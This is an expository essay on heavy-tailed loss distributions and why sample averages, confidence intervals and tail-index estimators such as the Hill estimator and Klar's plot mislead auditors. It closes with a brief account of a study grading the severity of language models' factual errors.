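# Heavy-tailed harms and the unreliability of average loss

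## Expected loss, sample averages and heavy tails

To estimate how much harm a decision procedure will do per decision in the long run, people usually start with the average harm in a sample of cases. An insurer averages the claims on a type of policy, and an engineer averages a machine-learning model's errors on a test set. The sample average is a safe estimate when no single case can be vastly more harmful than the rest. It becomes doubtful when harms are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely harmful cases are rare but still account for a significant share of the total harm. A sample of ordinary size may contain none of these cases, or one that outweighs all the others combined.

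Researchers in finance have long had this concern. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2014), in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, cite Mandelbrot and Fama, who documented power-law behaviour in asset prices in the early 1960s. Machine learning has the same problem wherever a model's mistakes differ enormously in how much harm they do.

### Loss, risk and the sample average

The loss of a decision is the harm it does, expressed as a non-negative number. Let X be the loss of one decision drawn at random from all the decisions the procedure will ever face. The expected loss, E[X], also called the risk in learning theory, is the true long-run mean of X. Nobody can observe it directly, but anyone with a sample of n decisions with losses X₁, …, Xₙ can compute the sample average, (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n, also called the empirical average loss.

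If the decisions are independent draws from one distribution and the expected loss is finite, the law of large numbers guarantees that the sample average converges to the expected loss as the number of decisions n grows. If the variance σ² is also finite, the mean-squared error of the sample average is exactly σ²/n, and by the central limit theorem its errors become approximately normal as n grows (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019, *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*). For large n, the sample average therefore misses the expected loss by at most σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n), except with probability δ, where the confidence parameter δ is the probability of a larger miss that the observer is willing to accept.

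Suppose losses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the sample contains 10,000 of them. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives an error of about 0.03. Requiring far more certainty, with δ = 0.000001, raises the error only to about 0.05, because δ enters through a logarithm. Statisticians call an error of this order, σ√(log(1/δ)/n), sub-Gaussian, because it is as small as normally distributed data would allow. The central limit theorem guarantees such an error only in the limit as n grows, and how large n must be depends on the distribution.

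Training a model relies on the same substitution. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* sets out the principle of empirical risk minimization, which is to choose the model with the smallest sample average loss, because nobody can compute the expected loss of each candidate. Suppose every candidate's sample average is within ε of its expected loss. The chosen model's sample average is no higher than that of the model with the lowest expected loss. Its expected loss is therefore at most 2ε above the lowest, since each of the two sample averages can be off by ε. In the numerical example above, an error of 0.03 for every candidate would leave the chosen model at most 0.06 worse than the best.

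The condition must hold for every candidate model at once, which is a stronger requirement than accuracy for one model fixed in advance. Vapnik stresses that this uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimization to reach the lowest risk as data accumulate. Proofs of it need some control over large losses. According to Brownlees and colleagues, essentially all of the theory assumes either that losses have a fixed upper bound or that their tails are sub-Gaussian, thinning out at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, raise a related worry about the classical theorems themselves, whose usual versions require a finite mean or variance that catastrophic losses may not have.

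### The Pareto law

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates thin tails with human weight and heavy tails with human wealth. No one weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined. Terminology varies, and Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, avoids "heavy tails" as ambiguous and reserves "fat tails" for extreme cases and power laws. Power laws are the most important case for averages, and the simplest of them is the Pareto distribution.

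A loss X follows the Pareto law with minimum 1 if, for every x of 1 or more,

P(X exceeds x) = x^(−α).

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold always divides the probability by the same factor, 2^α. At α = 3, a loss above 2,000 is an eighth as common as a loss above 1,000, and at α = 1.1 it is nearly half as common. In a normal distribution, each doubling of the distance from the mean divides the probability by a larger factor than the one before. Draws more than four standard deviations above the mean are about 700 times rarer than draws more than two above it, and draws more than eight above it are about 50 billion times rarer than draws more than four above.

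*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* points out that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. The usual claim is only that P(X > x) is roughly proportional to x^(−α) for large x, and this tail behavior is enough to determine which moments are finite. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) derives a Pareto-like tail for losses from a model in which damage jumps once a parameter passes a critical value, though the result depends on the model's assumptions about the jump.

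The mean follows from the fact that, for a non-negative loss, the expected value equals the area under the curve P(X exceeds x). Between 0 and 1 that area is 1. Beyond 1 it is the integral of x^(−α), which is 1/(α − 1) when α is above 1. The sum is

E[X] = α/(α − 1).

For a Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of 1, the expected loss is 3 at α = 1.5 and 11 at α = 1.1. The median, 2^(1/α), rises only from about 1.6 to about 1.9. At α = 1.1, only about 7% of losses exceed the mean.

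Splitting the losses into tenfold ranges shows why the mean can become infinite. At α = 1.1, losses between 1 and 10 contribute 2.26 to the expected loss, those between 10 and 100 contribute 1.80, and each later range contributes 79% as much as the one before, so the total is 11. At α = 1, every range contributes 2.3, so the total has no limit. Below α = 1, each range contributes more than the last.

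The same reasoning applies to squared losses, except that the border lies at α = 2. In general the mean of X^r is finite when r is below α and infinite otherwise. This gives three regimes:

| Tail index | Expected loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| α above 2 | finite | finite |
| α above 1, up to 2 | finite | infinite |
| α of 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

In the middle regime, there is a true expected loss to estimate, but the σ in the error formula is infinite, so the formula gives no useful bound. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, note that the law of large numbers still holds there but works extremely slowly, especially when α is just above 1. Although the variance is infinite, the mean of |X − E[X]|^r is finite for any r between 1 and α, such as r = 1.4 when α = 1.5, and some estimators of the mean need no more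 than that. In the bottom regime, any sample still has a finite average, but there is no finite long-run value for it to approach.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail index. In that notation, the mean is finite when α is above 2 and the variance is finite when α is above 3, which is equivalent to tail indices above 1 and 2.

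### The share of the worst cases

Heavy tails also concentrate the expected loss in a few cases, and the Pareto law gives the exact amount. Take the worst fraction s of all cases. They are the cases with losses above h = s^(−1/α), since a loss exceeds that value with probability s. Losses above h again follow a Pareto law with the same α, now with minimum h, so their mean is h times α/(α − 1). Multiply by their frequency s, divide by the overall mean α/(α − 1), and what remains is s × h. The worst fraction s of cases therefore carries the share

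s^(1 − 1/α)

of the expected loss. The formula requires α above 1, since otherwise there is no finite total to divide.

| Tail index α | Expected loss | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 28% |

Ignoring the largest one in a million losses would leave out a ten-thousandth of the expected loss at α = 3, but more than a quarter of it at α = 1.1. At α = 1.1, the ignored losses all exceed about 285,000, while the median loss is below 2.

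Vilfredo Pareto observed that 20% of the people in Italy owned 80% of the land. A Pareto law produces that ratio when its tail index α is about 1.16, so an index of 1.1 is not much more extreme than the familiar 80/20 rule.

Estimating the top 1%'s share of total loss from data, without knowing α, gives an answer that is too low on average. Taleb and Douady simulated Pareto samples with α = 1.1, where the true share is 0.658. The estimates averaged 0.486 for samples of 10,000 and still only 0.607 for samples of 100 million. Taleb and Douady trace the bias to how the estimate responds to extreme losses. A huge loss adds the same amount to the top 1%'s total and to the overall total, so each further increase in that loss raises the estimated share by less, and the share can never pass 100%. Samples that contain a huge loss therefore overshoot the true share by too little to offset the samples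 that fall short, and averaging over many samples does not remove the bias. The bias shrinks quickly as α rises above 1 and is weak near 2. Someone who uses a sample's concentration to check whether a few cases dominate the expected loss will thus tend to underestimate the problem when it is severe.

### An audit of 10,000 decisions

A simpler distribution than the Pareto allows every calculation by hand. Suppose that a system makes a very large number of decisions. Its everyday errors cost 1 per decision on average, with a small spread. In addition, one decision in 100,000 causes a catastrophe that costs 1,000,000. The expected loss is then

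1 + (1/100,000) × 1,000,000 = 1 + 10 = 11.

An auditor who does not know these numbers draws 10,000 decisions at random and records the loss from each to estimate the expected loss. About 91% (ten elevenths) of the expected loss comes from an event that occurs on average once in ten audits of this size.

The variance in this example is finite. A catastrophe adds 1,000,000² × (1/100,000), or 10^7, to the mean squared loss, and everything else is negligible, so the variance is about 10^7. The standard deviation is about 3,160, nearly 290 times the expected loss. Lugosi and Mendelson use a distribution of the same form, zero except for a value c with small probability p, to prove a limit on how accurate any estimator of the mean can be. The variance of their distribution is c²p(1 − p).

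Strictly speaking, then, the audit example does not have a heavy tail, since no loss can go much beyond 1,000,000. It represents a heavy tail cut off at that size. Any ceiling on losses removes the heavy tail in this strict sense. If every loss above 1,000,000 in a Pareto law with α = 1.1 counts as exactly 1,000,000, the variance drops from infinity to about 560,000. That is smaller than in the audit example because the Pareto loss reaches the ceiling only about once in four million cases. With the ceiling, theorems that require a finite variance apply, but the σ in them is still very large.

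The cut-off also hides our ignorance of how large a loss can be. In the audit example every catastrophe costs 1,000,000, so once one has occurred, only the frequency is left to learn. A Pareto harm has no typical size. At α = 1.1, losses above 1,000,000 average 11,000,000, and those above 11,000,000 average 121,000,000. About one in thirteen losses above any given level is more than ten times that level. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the power law is the only distribution that keeps its shape at every scale, which is why statisticians call it scale-free.

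*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) applies this point to how people talk about disasters. Words like "collapse" imply that a disaster either happens or does not, which makes sense only if disasters have a characteristic scale. Without one, the frequency of disasters does not determine the expected loss from them. In the audit example, a loss of 1,000,000 that occurs once in 100,000 decisions contributes 10 to the expected loss. If losses above 1,000,000 occur just as often but follow a Pareto tail, they contribute 110 when α = 1.1 and 30 when α = 1.5.

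## How the sample average fails

In the audit example, the true average loss is 11. An auditor who estimates it by averaging the losses of 10,000 decisions gets a result that depends almost entirely on how many catastrophes the sample contains, and most samples contain none.

### Too low, or far too high

A single decision avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99999, so a sample of 10,000 decisions contains no catastrophe with probability 0.99999^10,000, or 90.5%. Such a sample contains only everyday errors, and its average loss is close to 1. The probability of exactly one catastrophe is 9.0%, and that catastrophe adds 1,000,000/10,000 = 100 to the average.

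| Catastrophes in the sample | Probability | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | about 1 |
| 1 | 9.0% | about 101 |
| 2 | 0.45% | about 201 |
| 3 or more | 0.02% | about 301 or more |

No row of the table gives a sample average near 11. The sample average is still unbiased, because the averages in the rows, weighted by their probabilities, add up to 11. But unbiasedness describes the average over many audits, and most organisations will pay for only one audit.

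The low result is more dangerous because nothing in the data suggests that it is too low. Suppose that everyday losses have a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 sample standard deviations divided by √n on either side of the average. If the sample contains no catastrophe, the interval is 1 ± 0.02, and the audit looks extremely precise. If it contains one, the sample standard deviation rises to about 10,000 and the interval becomes 101 ± 196. This interval is too wide to be a useful estimate, but it includes the expected loss of 11, and its width shows the auditor that something is wrong. Over many audits, the interval contains the expected loss about 9.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

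An auditor who gets an average of 101 will also notice that it is due to a single loss, and may be tempted to discard that loss as an outlier. The other 9,999 losses average 1, so discarding the catastrophe replaces an estimate about nine times too high with one eleven times too low.

More data helps, but it takes a lot. With 100,000 decisions, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is still 37%, and it takes about 300,000 to bring that down to 5%. Seeing one catastrophe is also not enough to estimate how often they happen. With ten million decisions, a thousand times the original audit, the sample contains about 100 catastrophes, give or take 10, and the average is usually within about 1 of the true value.

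### What a finite variance guarantees

In the audit example, σ is about 3,160 and the root-mean-square error σ/√n is 31.6. No audit has an error close to that, because the errors are either 10 in one direction or at least 90 in the other. Lugosi and Mendelson argue for judging an estimator by how large its error can be at a stated probability δ, since the mean-squared error need not describe a typical error.

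Chebyshev's inequality turns the variance into a statement of that kind. It bounds the probability that a random quantity misses its mean by more than t by the variance divided by t². For the sample average, the bound is σ²/(nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives an error of

σ/√(nδ),

which the sample average exceeds with probability at most δ. The sub-Gaussian error, σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n), shrinks with n at the same rate, but the two differ greatly in how they respond to δ. For the audit example the numbers are:

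| Confidence parameter δ | Sub-Gaussian error | Chebyshev's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86 | 141 |
| 0.01 | 103 | 316 |
| 0.001 | 123 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 170 | 31,600 |

For some distributions the sample average does much better than Chebyshev's inequality guarantees, but for others the bound is nearly tight. A small change to the audit example shows the second case. Suppose the catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000,000 instead of 1,000,000, and occurs once in 10,000,000 decisions instead of once in 100,000. The variance stays at 10^7, and the expected loss falls to 1 + 1 = 2. Of a thousand audits of 10,000 decisions, about 999 contain no catastrophe and average 1. The remaining one averages about 1,001. Its error of 999 almost equals Chebyshev's bound at δ = 0.001, and is eight times the sub-Gaussian error.

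Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proves that for every sample size and every small δ, there is a distribution with variance σ² whose sample average misses the mean, with probability at least δ, by Chebyshev's bound times a factor close to 1. With 10,000 observations, the factor is about 0.99 at δ = 0.01 and 0.93 at δ = 0.05. So if an auditor knows nothing about the distribution except its finite variance, Chebyshev's bound is practically the best available guarantee for the sample average.

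The bad distribution changes with δ and n. If the distribution is fixed instead, the central limit theorem implies that the errors become normal as the sample grows. Catoni suggests this as one reason the weakness went unnoticed for so long. Another is that statisticians usually compare estimators by mean-squared error. By that measure, normal data are already the worst case for a given variance, so nobody saw a need to improve on the sample average for other data.

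A known bound on the kurtosis, which is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by σ⁴, improves the guarantee somewhat. At very high confidence, the error then grows like δ^(−1/4) instead of δ^(−1/2), and Catoni shows that the worst distributions come close to this rate. This is still faster than for normal data, where the error depends on δ only through a logarithm. The kurtosis in the audit example is about 100,000, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, so the bound would help little there.

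Catoni gives two practical reasons to care about very small values of δ. First, some quantities are critical enough that a large mistake is unacceptable even if it is improbable. Second, people may need to choose among many candidates. If someone compares K models on the same test data and wants all K estimates to hold at once with probability 95%, the simplest safe method is to allow each one a failure probability of 0.05/K. Catoni's example is choosing 10 parameters out of 100, which can be done in about 1.7 × 10^13 ways. Even if a search evaluates only a thousand of these combinations, the failure probability must account for all those it might have evaluated. With K = 1.7 × 10^13, the sub-Gaussian error is about 8 times σ/√n, and Chebyshev's error is about 19 million times σ/√n.

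### Slow convergence when the variance is infinite

When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the standard deviation σ is infinite, and so is Chebyshev's bound. The rate at which the average converges to the expected loss then follows from a generalisation of the central limit theorem. Paul Lévy published the first complete proof of this generalisation in 1937.

In place of the normal distribution, the generalised theorem has a family of limits called stable distributions. A distribution is stable if the sum of n independent draws from it has the same shape as a single draw, up to a shift and a change of scale. According to Janson (2011), in *Stable distributions*, the change of scale is always n^(1/α) for some α of at most 2, and the normal distribution is the case α = 2. When losses have a power-law tail with index α between 1 and 2, the sum of n losses, minus n times the expected loss,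 grows like n^(1/α) and approaches a stable distribution with the same α. Dividing by n gives the error of the sample average, which is of the order

n^(1/α)/n = n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

To halve the error, the sample must grow by a factor of 2^(α/(α−1)).

| Tail index α | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
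| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.16 (the 80/20 rule) | n^(−0.14) | about 150 times | about 18 million times |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

The share formula for the Pareto law shows where this rate comes from without a limit theorem. A sample of n losses contains, on average, one loss from the worst 1/n of all cases. Setting s = 1/n in the formula s^(1 − 1/α) shows that those cases carry a fraction n^(−(1 − 1/α)) of the expected loss, which is the same power of n. The uncertainty in the sample average is roughly the part of the expected loss that comes from cases so rare that a sample of n contains only about one of them.

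When α = 1.1, losses above about 4,330, the worst one in 10,000, account for 43% of the expected loss, or 4.8 out of 11. About 37% of samples of 10,000 contain no loss that large, and these samples average about 6.2. Even for a sample of a billion, 15% of the expected loss comes from cases so rare that the sample will contain only about one. Lugosi and Mendelson show that if all one assumes is a finite moment of order r, no estimator, including the sample average, can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−(1 − 1/r)).

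### Why the average usually falls short

The audit example gave a low answer nine times out of ten because its sample was too small to reliably contain the catastrophe. With a million decisions, the average is about as likely to be above 11 as below it. With a power-law tail and α between 1 and 2, the sample average remains more likely to fall below the true mean than above it, however large the sample.

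The reason lies in the shape of the limit. Stable distributions with α below 2 have a skewness parameter β between −1 and 1, which measures how the weight of the tails divides between right and left. Losses are never negative, so only the right tail is heavy, and β = 1. For α above 1, Janson notes that the location parameter of a stable distribution equals its mean. Because the generalised theorem subtracts the expected loss, the limit has mean zero. The probability ρ that a stable variable with location zero is positive follows from a formula of Zolotarev's, which *On the law of homogeneous stable functionals* (2015) quotes:

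ρ = 1/2 + (1/(πα)) · arctan(β tan(πα/2)).

Put β = 1. For α between 1 and 2, the angle πα/2 lies between 90 and 180 degrees. The arctangent only returns angles between −90 and 90 degrees, so what it gives back is πα/2 − π. Then

ρ = 1/2 + (πα/2 − π)/(πα) = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/α = 1 − 1/α.

*The lower tail problem for homogeneous functionals of stable processes* (Simon) gives the same value for stable processes that jump only upwards. The probability that the sample average is above the expected loss therefore tends to 1 − 1/α, and the probability that it is below tends to 1/α, which is 67% at α = 1.5 and 91% at α = 1.1.

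A single Pareto loss falls below the expected loss 93% of the time at α = 1.1 and 81% of the time at α = 1.5. As the sample grows without bound, the probability that the sample average falls below the expected loss drops only to 91% and 67%, respectively. The errors get smaller as the sample grows, but most are still underestimates.

Since the sample average is unbiased, the probability of falling short times the average shortfall must equal the probability of overshooting times the average excess. The rarer overestimates must therefore be larger. In the limit, the ratio of average excess to average shortfall is (1/α)/(1 − 1/α) = 1/(α − 1), so overshoots are on average twice as large as shortfalls at α = 1.5 and ten times as large at α = 1.1. The pattern is much the same in the audit, where the sample average is 10 too low or, less often, too high by a mean of about 95. A larger sample would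 remove this imbalance in the audit, but not at α = 1.1.

An organisation that audits many systems with heavy-tailed losses will mostly see reassuringly low averages. The few alarming ones will look like exceptions and will probably be overestimates. Neither kind of average is much help in estimating the true expected loss.

### The largest loss

In most of these overshoots, a single large loss accounts for the excess. For the Pareto law with minimum 1, the largest of n independent losses is below x with probability (1 − x^(−α))^n, because all n losses must be below x. The largest loss divided by n is its contribution to the sample average. The table applies these calculations to samples of 10,000.

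| Tail index α | Expected loss | Contribution of the largest loss: exceeded in half of samples | Exceeded in one sample in 10 | Exceeded in one sample in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 28 |

At α = 3 the largest loss hardly matters even in an unlucky sample. At α = 1.1, in one sample of 10,000 losses out of a hundred, a single decision adds at least 28 to the average, although the expected loss is only 11. The last two columns also show how the extreme contribution grows as we require more confidence. Each tenfold reduction in δ multiplies it by about 10^(1/α), which is 4.6 at α = 1.5 and 8.1 at α = 1.1.

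Probability theorists call a distribution subexponential if a very large sum of independent draws from it is almost always due to one very large draw, and power laws belong to this class. According to *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021), Armendáriz and Loulakis proved the stronger result that, when the sum is large enough, the other draws behave like ordinary draws from the original distribution. An auditor who sees a very high average should therefore expect to find one enormous loss and otherwise normal-looking data. With thin tails, a very high average would instead come from many losses that were each somewhat above normal.

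*Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) collects the main theorems on how the largest draw compares with the total. Nguyen is interested in wireless networks, where the largest term is the useful signal and all the others are interference, so a dominant term helps. The same mathematics applies to losses, where a dominant term is a problem.

When the tail index is between 1 and 2, a theorem of Bingham and Teugels shows that the ratio of the largest draw to the error of the sum (the sum minus its expected value) approaches a fixed distribution as n grows. If the error came from many small contributions cancelling imperfectly, the ratio would shrink to zero instead. Even in large samples, then, the error of the average is of the same order as the largest loss's contribution to the average.

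O'Brien proved that the largest loss eventually becomes a negligible share of the total if and only if the mean is finite. This can take a very long time. The largest loss grows like n^(1/α) and the total like n, so the share falls at the same rate as the error. At α = 1.1, halving the share takes about 2,048 times as much data.

For α below 1, where the expected loss is infinite and the sample average grows without limit, the share never becomes negligible. Bingham and Teugels showed that the expected ratio of the sum to its largest term tends to

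1/(1 − α).

For Pareto losses, this result has a short derivation. Let M be the largest loss. The other n − 1 losses are all smaller than M, and for large M a loss below M averages about M^(1−α) · α/(1 − α). The sum of the others divided by M is therefore about n · M^(−α) · α/(1 − α). Here M^(−α) is the probability that one further loss would exceed M. Averaged over all samples, that probability is 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 losses is equally likely to be the largest. So n · M^(−α) averages about 1, and the ratio of the other losses' sum to M averages about α/(1 − α). Adding 1 for M itself gives 1/(1 − α).

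At α = 0.5 the expected ratio of the total to the largest loss is 2, and at α = 0.9 it is 10. The largest loss's average share of the total is at least 1 − α, because the mean of a reciprocal is never less than the reciprocal of the mean. The largest loss therefore accounts, on average, for at least half of the total at α = 0.5 and at least a tenth at α = 0.9, whether the sample contains a thousand losses or a billion. The share varies from sample to sample however large n becomes, so a second audit of the same size could find a quite different share. Nguyen adds that the limiting share rises steadily as α falls. Near α = 0 the largest loss is practically the whole total.

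## How heavy the tails of real harms are, and how to tell

How badly a sample average can fail depends on the tail index α, which an auditor has to estimate from the few largest losses on record. Statisticians have several plots and one simple formula for doing this. These tools distinguish thin tails from heavy ones fairly well, but they do much worse near α = 1, where the expected loss stops being finite.

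### The log-log survival plot

Sort the losses by size. For each loss, plot the fraction of the sample that exceeds it, with logarithmic scales on both axes. For the Pareto law with minimum 1, taking logarithms gives

log P(X exceeds x) = −α log x,

which is a straight line with slope −α. A thin tail bends downwards more and more steeply instead. If only the large losses follow a power law, only the right-hand part of the plot is straight, and the analyst reads α from the slope there.

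The right-hand part also has the least data, and its last few points depend on only one, two or three losses. Each point counts all the losses beyond it, so neighbouring points share most of their data, and a chance excess of large losses produces a long smooth stretch that is easy to mistake for a straight line. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, also warn that fitting a line to the logarithms of rank and size can give a biased index in small samples.

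### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator avoids drawing a line. Choose a threshold h and keep only the j losses above it. If the tail is Pareto, the probability that such a loss exceeds h·e^t is e^(−αt). The natural logarithm of X/h, the log excess, therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The estimate of α is one divided by the average log excess:

α ≈ j / (log(X₁/h) + … + log(X_j/h)).

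The log excesses follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of j of them has a relative error of about 1/√j. The Hill estimator is the reciprocal of that average, so it has about the same relative error and a standard error of about α/√j.

Suppose 50 extreme losses give an estimate of 1.1. The standard error is 1.1/√50, or 0.16, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to about 1.4. For a Pareto loss with minimum 1, the expected loss is 3.5 at the upper end of this interval, 11 at the estimate itself, and infinite at every value up to 1. These 50 losses are therefore too few to tell whether the mean is finite. If the estimate stayed at 1.1, it would take about 465 extremes to bring the lower end of the interval above 1, or a sample of 46,500 if the tail is the worst 1% of losses. An estimate further from 1 needs far less data. At 0.65, the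 formula puts the whole interval below 1 with 14 extremes, although a normal approximation is crude for so few.

The standard error assumes that the losses above h follow a power law. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that follow some other law, while a high one leaves too few for a reliable estimate. Analysts usually plot the estimate against j and look for a stretch where it stays level. Chen and colleagues add that the estimator can be sensitive to small samples and to dependence between losses, as when one storm causes many of them.

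In the audit example, the Hill estimator would mislead almost every auditor. Suppose the everyday losses are exponential with mean 1. In the 90.5% of audits that contain no catastrophe, the 50 largest of the 10,000 losses all exceed about 5.3, and the estimate is near 6, with an interval from about 4.5 to 8, which looks like strong evidence of a harmless tail. One catastrophe in the sample lowers the estimate only to about 2.5, because the estimator uses logarithms and a loss of 1,000,000 has a log excess of about 12. The estimator measures how quickly the observed losses thin out, so it gives no information about a kind of loss that is missing from the sample.

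### Two plots of the excess

The mean excess at a threshold u is the average amount by which losses above u exceed u. For a Pareto loss, those above u average uα/(α − 1), so the mean excess is

u/(α − 1).

For Pareto losses, the plot of mean excess loss over a threshold u against u is a rising straight line, with slope 2 at α = 1.5 and slope 10 at α = 1.1. For exponential losses the line is flat. Insurance analysts use the plot to judge whether a Pareto tail fits their claims.

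When α is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold, but the plot still shows a curve because the averages of any sample are finite. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, cites a proof by Ghosh and Resnick that this curve does not converge to a fixed one as the sample grows, even after rescaling. A second sample of the same size could produce a quite different curve, so the analyst has to know that the mean is finite before using the plot. When α is between 1 and 2, the curve does converge, but the usual confidence bounds around it require a finite variance, which these tails lack.

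Klar proposes a plot without this requirement. At each threshold u, take every pair of losses above u and average the quantity

|X₁ − X₂| / (X₁ + X₂).

Klar's plot takes pairs of losses that both exceed a threshold and shows the mean of their difference divided by their sum. This ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so its mean exists for any distribution. Klar proves that for continuous losses with a smallest possible value and no upper limit, the plot is level at every threshold if and only if the losses are Pareto. The height of the plot then gives α. If R is the smaller loss in a pair divided by the larger, the ratio equals (1 − R)/(1 + R). For Pareto losses, R is below r with probability r^α whatever the threshold, so the mean depends only on α. At α = 1, R is uniform between 0 and 1 and the mean is 2 log 2 − 1, about 0.386. The mean is higher for heavier tails (0.571 at α = 0.5) and lower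 for lighter ones (0.227 at α = 2).

Klar tried the plot on 2,167 large fire insurance claims from Denmark. The mean-excess plot of these claims rises in a reasonably straight line. Klar's plot is roughly level, and its readings at three thresholds correspond to α = 1.40, 1.70 and 1.82. Given the confidence intervals, all three are compatible with a Pareto tail, and they agree with earlier estimates between 1.4 and 2.0. The claims therefore appear to have a finite mean and infinite variance. The remaining uncertainty about α matters because halving the error of the average claim takes about 11 times as much data if α is 1.40, but only about 5 times as much if it is 1.82.

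The second dataset contains 40 losses of at least 2 million dollars from wind catastrophes. Earlier studies had fitted a Pareto law to them with indices between 0.605 and 0.791, which imply an infinite mean, and goodness-of-fit tests had not rejected it. Klar's plot starts at 0.45 and falls to 0.33 for the 15 largest losses and 0.16 for the 10 largest, whereas a Pareto law would keep it level. Under a Pareto law, these heights would correspond to α = 0.79, 1.26 and 2.89. Klar concludes that the Pareto model is wrong for these data. The earlier tests had little power to reject it with only 40 losses.

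### The lognormal alternative

A loss is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. All its moments are finite, however wide its spread, so choosing a lognormal instead of a Pareto tail can turn an infinite expected loss into a finite one. The two can be nearly identical over the range that a sample covers.

Suppose losses are lognormal, the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2.7, and an auditor applies the Hill estimator to the worst 50 of 5,000 losses. The average log excess for the worst 1% of this distribution is about 0.9, so the auditor will typically estimate a tail index near 1.1 and may conclude that the tail is Pareto. The table compares the two distributions above the threshold h.

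| Loss above | Pareto tail, α = 1.1 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| h | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10h | 1 in 1,260 | 1 in 1,350 |
| 100h | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 1,000h | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1.9 million |

In a sample of 5,000, the auditor should expect about four losses above 10h under either distribution, and probably none above 100h. That is too few to tell the distributions apart. Yet losses above h average 11h under the Pareto law and only 4.6h under the lognormal, so choosing the Pareto more than doubles the estimated loss from the worst 1% of cases, and the data barely constrain that choice.

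### Published tail indices

Chen and colleagues review studies that fitted infinite-mean models to real losses. The table adds the wind and fire data that Klar examined.

| Harm | Tail index α | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Wind catastrophes | 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 losses |
| Danish fire claims | 1.4 to 2.0 | 2,167 claims |
| Operational losses in eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | more than 40,000 losses |
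| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | seismic theory |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | number not in the review |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | number not in the review |
| Pandemic deaths | 1 or less | number not in the review |

The largest dataset in the table, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's data on operational losses, does not settle whether the mean loss is finite. Moscadelli found an index below 1 for six of the eight business lines, but only two of the six were significantly below 1 at the 95% level, so the other four could still have a finite mean. The cyber and nuclear indices are far enough below 1 that a few dozen extremes would show that the mean is infinite, if the losses really follow a power law. The wind data show how much depends on that condition. For pandemics, Cirillo and Taleb had to transform the death counts before analysing them, because deaths cannot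 exceed the world's population.

Chen and colleagues chose these examples to show that infinite-mean models occur in practice, so the table does not represent hazards in general. They also cite the Swiss Solvency Test, an insurance standard whose default indices for most major damage losses lie between 1 and 2. In their examples, infinite-mean models fit better overall than finite-mean ones, though they add that nobody can be sure such a model generated any real dataset. An analyst can always cut the distribution off at a ceiling, but Chen and colleagues warn that the results then often depend heavily on how the analyst does it.

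### Error severity in language models

No comparable set of measured costs exists for AI systems. The closest thing to a tail measurement is *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a study of how serious language models' factual errors are. Wang put 10,000 questions written by a language model to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The questions cover eight subjects, including law, biology and finance, at five levels of difficulty. The largest models use about 37 billion parameters at a time, and the study includes no proprietary models.

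Other language models then scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented) in steps of 0.5. A wrong year for a major event counts as 2, and a made-up court case as 4. Two judges scored each answer, and a third was added when their scores differed by more than 1 point. The judges often disagreed. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.545, where 1 means perfect agreement. Three human experts who scored 519 of the answers had a reliability of 0.85.

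Wang summarises the scores with the Gutenberg–Richter law from seismology, in which the number of earthquakes of at least a given magnitude falls by a factor of 10^b for each additional unit of magnitude. A small b means that severe errors are common relative to mild ones. Wang estimates b with, in effect, the Hill estimator. The average excess over a threshold replaces the average log excess because an earthquake's magnitude is already a logarithm of its size. The standard error is again at least b/√n for n errors above the threshold.

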